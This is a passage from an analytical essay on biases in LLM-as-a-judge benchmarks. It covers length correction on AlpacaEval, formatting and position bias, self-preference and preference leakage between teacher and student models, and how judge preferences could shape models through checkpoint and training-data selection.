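First, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each pair of answers:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

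The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general advantage of model m over the baseline b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ_m is the strength of the length effect for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional stretch of text counts for less. The third term allows for the difficulty of the request x, because a model may be weak at, say, coding. The difficulties were estimated from all models together and the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model would not change the old scores.

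Second, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and averaged the predicted probabilities over all requests to get the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, that its length coefficient is 0.8, and that difficulty plays no role. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. Adding this to −0.4 gives 0.21, which is a win rate of 55%. If its answers are one standard deviation shorter, the total is −1.01 and the win rate is 27%. Setting the length term to zero gives a win rate of logistic(−0.4), or 40%, in both cases, so the model appeared to beat the baseline only because its answers were longer.

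On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4-Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It works less well on a model that writes tersely on request, perhaps because short answers also omit things. It also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters, and the regression would then attribute the losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced it to 12.2%, still above the original 3.7%.

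Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that AlpacaEval had given length more weight than people do. If its judge had favored long answers only as much as Arena voters did, controlling for length should have lowered the correlation.

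The changes in rank are also evidence about which models had been exploiting the judge. The models that fell furthest were open models trained on preferences, including one built on 01.AI's Yi-34B-Chat that lost eight places. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat gained five places, rising from 26.5% to 36.6%, because its answers were about a quarter shorter than the baseline's. Claude 3 Opus also gained five. At least in early 2024, Alibaba's main chat model doesn't seem to have been tuned to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers.

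The correction removes only the effect of length. Dubois and colleagues point out that judges also favour lists and their own answers, and that the regression could be extended to adjust for such features, but they didn't do this. (LMSYS later made a similar adjustment for formatting in Chatbot Arena, where the voters are human.) DeepSeek-V3's large lead on AlpacaEval could therefore still be partly due to formatting.

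### Formatting, tone and order

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In some pairs, the answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other. The ideal verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown (or longer) answer minus the share for the other one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

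| Judge | Developer | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four model judges. Two annotators are very few, but the gap between them and most of the model judges is wide.

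Zhou and colleagues set a harder test. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked and used a Gemini model to rewrite them so that the worse answer gained an attractive feature and the better one lost it. A second Gemini model checked that the better answer was still better. They measured the percentage of the judges' correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. To test the effect of presentation order, they just put the worse answer first.

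| Judge | Developer | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Citations | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Moonshot AI | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 45.8% |
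| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenAI | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 28.2% | 52.8% |

Some of these reversals are just instability. Across all the biases tested, o4-mini changed 476 verdicts from right to wrong and 273 from wrong to right, so I would not read much into rates near 10%. Length and formatting stood out for most judges, while a confident tone and citations had much less effect on the stronger ones.

Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, probably persists, at least in weaker judges. Zheng and colleagues found that when two answers were similar, GPT-4 favoured the first in 30% of cases and the second in 5%. Soumik found almost no position bias (0.04 or less), but he tested it with identical answers, which Zheng and colleagues had already noticed judges reliably call a tie. Position bias matters little for homogenization because developers can't choose where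 their answers appear, so it makes scores noisier without rewarding any particular way of writing.

Researchers have catalogued many other biases. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, list twelve and test each by altering an answer or the judge's instructions to see whether the verdict changes. For example, they might attach an invented citation or tell the judge that 90% of people prefer one answer. Zhou and colleagues also list twelve, which they sort into superficial quality, context, presentation and identity. They leave out one bias from the earlier list, a tendency to overlook bad reasoning, because they consider it an error rather than a bias. Neither list includes favouring a moral or political position. The closest entries concern flattery of the user and cues about an author's gender or race.

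### Stated criteria and actual weights

A judge could have all these biases and still care mostly about accuracy. Feuer and colleagues tried to find out how much each consideration weighs. They used Arena-Hard to compare several versions of Meta's small Llama-3-8B, trained in different ways, with a few other models. They replaced the judge's instructions with five explicit criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge had to give a verdict on each criterion and then an overall verdict, and the new instructions told it not to favour longer answers. Four judges took part, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. These are the average correlations between models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores:

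| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly reweight the criteria, putting style near the top and almost ignoring conciseness. They seem right about conciseness. I am less sure about style, because the judge may form one general impression and repeat it under several headings. Their analysis of 12,000 judgments supports this possibility, since scores for correctness, completeness and style moved together so closely that a single factor accounted for much of the variation in all three. A correlation of 0.999 between style scores and overall verdicts could therefore mean either that style decides the verdict or that the judge gives high style scores to any answer it prefers.

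The judge's style scores also departed from its instructions, which defined good style as varied, conversational prose without "unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions, and pat summaries". Feuer and colleagues print an answer about building a chatbot from the model with the highest overall score, a Llama variant. It opens with "What a fantastic idea!", continues with bold headings and one list after another, and ends by wishing the user good luck. This is poor style by the written definition, but the model must have scored very well on style, because style scores tracked overall scores almost perfectly.

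Their second experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. They changed one feature at a time in all of this model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again. The last column applies the percentages to a hypothetical starting score of 40.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score | A score of 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% | 37 |
| One important fact reversed | 13% | 35 |
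| Shortened as much as possible | 63% | 15 |
| Rude, sarcastic tone | 96% | 2 |

The judge penalized brevity nearly five times as heavily as a factual error, but the changes differed greatly in size. The researchers reversed one fact in a long answer, such as whether to put data into a consistent format, whereas the shortening and the sarcasm affected every line. The shortened answers also lost substance. The original chatbot answer recommended specific software libraries for several steps, but in places the short version only said to choose some. A human reader is also unlikely to have enjoyed the sarcasm, since the rewriting model was told to annoy the reader. The experiment shows that this judge is lenient about isolated errors and severe about tone, but it doesn't show how far human judgments differ from the judge's.

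When Feuer and colleagues took another model's answers and added genuine references to make them look scholarly, the score fell by almost half, and GPT-4o-mini often described the citations as unnecessary. They also replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums and found that the ranking of models barely changed. This is some evidence against the idea that programming skill explains the Arena-Hard gain of DeepSeek's coding model, although the models they ranked were small variants of one Llama model, which may differ less in programming skill than DeepSeek's models do.

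To check judged scores against tests with fixed answers, the researchers combined 19 such tests into SOS-Bench, which has over 150,000 questions on knowledge, following instructions and safety. Training the top model on pairs of better and worse answers had more than doubled its Arena-Hard score, from 18.0 to 40.8. On SOS-Bench, its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, its instruction score rose from 36.6 to 38.5, and its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9. The researchers say judges' preferences do not correlate with any of the three. The top model's safety gain is an exception, but the gain in two other models was under one point.

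### Attempts to remove the biases

The oldest remedy for position bias is to have the model judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order, and call a tie if the verdicts disagree. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. But on a set of trick questions, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% because many correct verdicts became ties.

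His most successful method combined the swap with step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria to score. Agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed for GPT-4o. Claude's bias towards markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73, so a judge can agree with people much more often and still keep its formatting bias. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced Claude's bias to 0.49, which is still large.

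Zhou and colleagues retrained the judge itself, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on comparisons in which a flawed answer was superficially appealing, and rewarded it for choosing the better answer. The share of correct verdicts that it reversed fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these examples lowered it only to 20.7%. GPT-4o wrote most of the flawed answers, checked them and wrote the example reasoning for the first stage of training, so even this attempt in China to build a less biased judge relied on an OpenAI model's judgment.

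These methods were not yet available when Chinese companies reported their scores in 2024. DeepSeek's results used only two controls, which were swapping the order of answers on Arena-Hard and adjusting for length on AlpacaEval.

### Whether the taste is OpenAI's

A model judge's preference could spread one company's style only if the preference is specific to that company's models. If people share it, developers would move towards that style anyway by listening to their users, and if all model judges share it, the choice of judge would make no difference.

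People and model judges both tend to prefer longer answers. Human annotators on MT-Bench favoured them, and length misled judges from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhou's test. Claude Sonnet 4, however, slightly preferred shorter answers when the extra text was padding. People also seem to share some of the judges' indifference to substance. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight strong models and found that rankings from Chatbot Arena's human votes had correlations of only 0.65 and 0.68 with two collections of answer-key tests. The correlations for Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge, were lower still, at 0.51 and 0.40.

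Model judges seem to reward heavy formatting more than people do, but OpenAI's GPT-4o was an exception. It was the only one of Soumik's five judges that rewarded markdown about as much as his annotators did. This counts against the theory, because a developer would have gained more from headings and bullet points with Gemini or Claude as the judge. However, DeepSeek-V3 was graded by GPT-4-Turbo, and neither Soumik nor Zhou and colleagues tested the version used.

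There is little evidence that GPT-4 has preferences that other judges lack. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the French model Mistral Large judge the same five models on AlpacaEval. All three ranked them in the same order, with GPT-4-Turbo first. The win rates varied more. An older GPT-4 got 30.2% from GPT-4-Turbo, 20.5% from Claude and 34.3% from Mistral Large. The five models differed too much in strength for the test to reveal a subtle preference, and a judge may still favour related models for reasons other than length or layout. But the best-measured preferences would push models towards long, tidy, blandly polite answers, which judges from several companies reward. If a Chinese developer padded answers to raise their scores from GPT-4-Turbo, the padding would probably have raised their scores from DeepSeek-R1 too.

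## Whether judges favour their own model family

The choice of judge would matter much more if judges favoured their own model family, the models one developer builds from shared data, methods or ancestry. A GPT-4 judge would then reward models for resembling OpenAI's in particular.

Self-preference means that a judge scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Showing that GPT-4 often picks its own answers isn't enough to establish this, because those answers may be better. Researchers disagree about the size of the effect largely because they measure quality in different ways. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and judged a text, not that the model is self-aware.

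### Recognition and familiarity

Zheng and colleagues had already raised this problem for model judges, calling it self-enhancement bias. Panickssery and colleagues asked whether judges prefer their own texts because they can recognise them. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model pairs of unsigned summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written.

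GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges also favoured their own summaries, which the researchers could detect without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. These shares add up to 130%, so at least one judge must overrate its own summaries. The real shares added up to more than 100% for every pair of models, though researchers can't tell from the sum alone which judge is biased.

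The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In another test, the researchers showed the models summaries with the author labels swapped. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name on one of the two collections of articles, but the labels made no clear difference on the other. The researchers accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

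Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a simpler cause, which is that judges favour text they find predictable. They first measured self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when they preferred its own answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42.5%) when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges.

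That figure probably overstates the bias. If GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 comparisons and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time, they will choose the other answer 18 times, 9 of them by mistake. A flawless judge would agree with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4 but only 9 of the 18 votes against it. That gap would give the judge a bias score of 0.49 even though it has no bias. GPT-4 won 88% of the votes in this collection, so voters' mistakes could account for much of GPT-4's bias score.

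To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts each successive fragment of a text. Most of the open models they tested gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people. For most of the models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so self-preference would be a by-product of familiarity. On a leaderboard, any developer whose model wrote in a way familiar to the judge would then benefit.

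The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they never tested the familiarity explanation on the judge with the highest bias score. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) later found that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and answer length than to perplexity. Familiarity is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears.

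An example from Wataoka and colleagues suggests what a judge could pass on in this way. A user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gives one, while GPT-4 first explains that, as a language model, it can't see the user's surroundings. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The disclaimer is partly a matter of tone and partly a convention about how an assistant should describe itself.

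### Models trained on the judge's writing

Strict self-preference helps only the judge itself, but a Chinese developer's model could benefit if it had learned from text written by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 requests, then trained copies of two base models, France's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The six resulting "students" competed in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by the three models that wrote the answers.

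The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j), the win rates that this student gets from the two judges. The score for a pair of models is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

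Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's student wins 20% more often than its average when its own teacher is the judge. If there are no ties, the same is true of Gemini's student, and the score is 20%. When each student averages 50%, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points.

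| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large whenever Gemini is one of the judges and almost absent when it isn't. The score adds the two judges' biases together, so Gemini may be the only biased judge of the three. Or GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 may write so similarly that each favours the other's student as much as its own. Neither explanation supports the idea that GPT-4o favours a specifically OpenAI-like style that Llama-3.3 doesn't share.

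For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judges were related to the teachers:

| Judges | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 23.6% |
| The same series (GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Pro) | 8.9% |
| An older series (GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-1.0-Pro) | 2.8% |

The middle row comes closest to the leaderboards, where GPT-4-Turbo is the judge. Distance may not be the only cause of the drop to 2.8%. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge that often changes its verdict when the answers swap places, which would pull both students' win rates towards 50%.

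The preference persisted when Li and colleagues trained new Mistral models on answers written by the first students, so that no text came directly from GPT-4o or Gemini. The score was 19.3% when they reused the original requests and 22.3% with new ones. A developer could therefore pick up the advantage from second-hand data without using an OpenAI model. The advantage grew with the share of training text from the teacher, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared.

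The judges mostly failed to recognise their own students' answers. Shown two answers, GPT-4o picked out its student's 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. However, a small classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from in 82.4% of cases, so the answers did contain a recognisable signature. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing only the wording lowered it to 11.2%. Much of these judges' preference for related models therefore comes from writing style, although the rest may come from content or from style that the rewriting missed.

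None of these scores uses human judgments, so Li and colleagues separately checked GPT-4's choices against human comparisons of pairs of answers. One answer in each pair came from a model they class as a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Telling the judge about the problem didn't help, but correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

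The effect on a public ranking looks much smaller. AlpacaEval ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena's voters did. With only three models, many other differences between the two rankings could explain that gap.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges give higher scores to the models most like themselves, regardless of who trained them. They measured likeness by how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions.

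Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracy as these would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the correct one a probability of 70% on average. Expected agreement is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 52%. If observed agreement is 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that share many wrong answers score close to 1.

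The researchers used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers and gave the free answers to nine judges, which marked each one right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41% against Llama's 51%.

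Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects ability, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. Most of the lower correlations were for the larger judges.

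Favouritism may be the wrong word for this, because a judge that mistakes a false claim for a true one will accept it from any model that makes the same mistake, whatever the style of the answer. All nine judges were Qwen, Llama, Gemma or Ministral models, so the experiment didn't test GPT-4 as a judge. CAPA measures agreement about facts and problems, not about tone or values. A developer could exploit this tendency by making a model share the judge's mistakes, but not by copying its headings, and those mistakes would lower the model's score on any test with an answer key.

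### Separating bias from uncertainty

Researchers can also use tests with known answers to check when a judge is right to prefer itself. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compare their own answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful when the reverse is true.

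On mathematics questions where only one answer was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model rarely gives the only wrong answer. Stronger judges were more accurate overall, but they were also more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

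Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that even the 86% isn't evidence of self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is correct, and will often pick a wrong one no matter who wrote it. They therefore added a control. For every question on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's, they found another model whose answer was also worse, and put it in place of the judge's own. Self-preference is the difference between the two results:

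self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

They applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
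| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. (The abstract words this figure differently, but the conclusion gives the share exceeding the control as 10.4%.) With the control applied, half of the experiments no longer had statistically significant results.

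The average understates the bias that remains in some judges. If a judge favours other models' wrong answers over its own, its bias is counted as reduced by more than 100%. In mathematics, seven of the eleven judges did this, so the average reduction reached 98.8% even though Qwen2.5-72B still had a bias of 20 points. On MMLU, all five sizes of Qwen2.5 still showed significant self-preference.

GPT-4's result is a serious problem for the early evidence. On the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 was less likely to choose the weaker summary when it was its own than when it was another model's. This finding rests on 104 summaries from one collection and 59 from the other, which gave a similar result. GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker, and anyone who distrusts GPT-4 as a judge has some reason to distrust GPT-5 too. Even so, this is the best-controlled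 test of the original GPT-4, and it found no favouritism towards its own writing.

The control is less useful for measuring family preference. A substitute answer only has to come from another model that did as badly, so it can come from the judge's own family. If Qwen2.5-72B favoured every Qwen model equally, subtracting a Qwen substitute would remove the family preference along with the uncertainty.

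### Newer judges and checklists

Pombal and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5, with a method that should leave less room for taste. The judge goes through a list of criteria and decides whether the answer meets each one, rather than comparing answers or giving an overall grade. In two of the tests, a program could check every decision, such as whether a text contains commas or whether a piece of code passes a particular test.

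The researchers counted how often a judge passed answers that had failed a criterion, then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For code, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. For instructions such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, which could easily be chance.

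GPT-5's ratio of 20 is based on few errors, since 97% of its decisions about code were correct. Wrongly passing 1% of the failures in other models' code and 20% of those in its own would produce this ratio. The cause could be something other than leniency, because a model that misunderstands a programming problem when it writes the code may misunderstand it again as the judge. Pombal and colleagues also sorted the problems into four groups by difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was zero for the easiest group and between 7 and 15 for the other three, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

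Among the open models, self-preference was considerably stronger when the judge compared two answers directly, as on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, than when it used a checklist. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Chinese judges are no more uniform than American ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team in Chengdu, tested 20 judges, 11 of them Chinese and none from OpenAI. The team used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as practically equal. They calculated how often a judge chose its own answer regardless of which was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

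| Judge | Developer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | Meituan | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +0.23 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek | +0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | −0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.23 |

Three DeepSeek models gave three different results, so self-preference doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a developer's models. The measure also doesn't remove a judge's general preferences. The subtracted baseline counts every outside pair in both directions, so it can't exceed one half and mostly reflects how consistent the judge is. A judge that rates long lists highly and also writes them would therefore appear to favour itself. Some of the scores may also reflect disagreement with GPT-5 and Gemini about which answers are equally good.

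### Changing the judge

If judges strongly favoured their own families, replacing a judge with one from another family should reorder a leaderboard. That didn't happen at the top of AlpacaEval, where Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large also put GPT-4-Turbo first. The published correlations for Arena-Hard's four judges compare each judge's ranking with that of human voters, so they don't show whether Claude, for example, moved Claude models up.

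Pombal and colleagues provide a more direct comparison from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Twelve models judged one another's answers, and the researchers compared every score with one based on the majority vote of five judges. They also subtracted each judge's general leniency. The table shows how many points, out of 100, a judge added to or took from four of the models:

| Judge | GPT-5 | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-235B |
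|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −2.0 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.9 | −0.3 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | −5.2 | +0.3 | −2.3 |

GPT-5 raises its own score by enough to decide a close ranking, but the two OpenAI models lower each other's scores. GPT-5 rates Anthropic's and Alibaba's models more favourably than the other OpenAI model. Google's Gemma 3 27B lowers GPT-5's score by 7.5 points, though this may reflect weak judging, since it also adds about four points to each of several weaker models, including Meta's. The clearest family effect in the full results is among Google's models. The smallest Gemma judge adds 10.9 points to its own score, 8.5 to Gemma 3 12B's and 5.8 to Gemma 3 27B's. The majority vote includes one judge from each of the five families, so it may hide some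 of the bias.

If GPT-5 favoured only its own answers, the bias would inflate OpenAI's leaderboard position but give Chinese developers no reason to imitate GPT-5. AlpacaEval 2.0 is different because its judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is also the baseline that other models are compared against. Any self-preference there lowers the win rates of all outside models, and a model that writes more like GPT-4-Turbo would probably lose less.

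In the experiment closest to this situation, Alibaba's base model Qwen-2.5-14B did better with GPT-4o or Gemini as the judge if it had been trained on that judge's answers. Li and colleagues found the smallest effect on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger effects on writing and programming. The effect was also larger when a judge justified its verdict by fairness than by completeness. This is a hint that judges might favour related models on normative questions too, but GPT-4o assigned the categories and the requests weren't designed to test values.

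Family membership is also becoming hard to define. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how the American company Nvidia trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B further and reported its results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard v2. The training signal came from comments by more than 7,000 human annotators, which DeepSeek-V3 had turned into short criteria. A judge that favoured its own family could treat this model as American, Chinese or neither.

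The student models resembled their teachers because of their training data, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA-7B. A leaderboard would increase this resemblance only if developers noticed that data written by GPT-4 raised their scores and so used more of it.

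## How a benchmark score changes a model

A benchmark score can spread a judge's preferences only if a developer acts on it, because running a benchmark does not change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Developers have the least effect when they compare several finished versions and release the one with the highest score. They can have more effect by using a judge to choose the examples a model learns from, and they usually have the most by rewarding the model during training for each answer the judge rates highly.

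### Choosing among versions

A training run saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and developers often try several settings. Suppose a developer tests n of these candidates on a judged benchmark and releases the winner. We want to know how much more of some trait, such as a habit of writing lists, the winner will have than the average candidate.

Let S be a candidate's score and T its amount of the trait, both measured in standard deviations from the candidates' average. If the correlation between them is r, then

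T = r × S + e

where e is the part of the trait unrelated to the score, which averages zero. The winner's expected score is M(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, so

expected shift in the trait = r × M(n)

For ten candidates M is 1.54, and a correlation of 0.3 gives a shift of 0.3 × 1.54, or 0.46 standard deviations. Adding more candidates helps less and less:

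| Candidates | M(n) | Shift if r = 0.3 | Shift if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.59 |

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent, that their scores are normally distributed, that the trait rises linearly with the score, and that the developer chooses by that score alone. In practice, the trait probably shifts less than the formula predicts. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly identical, so ten of them offer less choice than ten independent models. A developer who also cares about mathematics and coding tests is choosing by a mixture of scores, which is probably less correlated with a tendency to write lists.

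The shift is also small because the candidates are all versions of one company's model and differ little from one another. Suppose they use lists in 50% of their answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Choosing the best of ten raises the expected share to only 50.9%. In about a third of such contests, the winner would use fewer lists than the average candidate.

If the developer trained ten new candidates from each round's winner, and these varied as much as the previous ten, five rounds would produce a total shift of 2.3 standard deviations. That is still less than 5 percentage points in this example, and it requires a judge with the same preferences in every round. Companies that test private variants on Chatbot Arena select among them in the same way, but use visitors' votes.

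### Choosing the training data

A judge has more influence if it picks the individual answers a model learns from, because ten answers to one request usually differ much more than the average styles of ten checkpoints. Suppose a model's answers to a request vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with the judge's score. By the same formula, keeping the highest-scoring of ten answers makes the average training example 46 words longer, and a model trained on these examples will tend to write longer answers.

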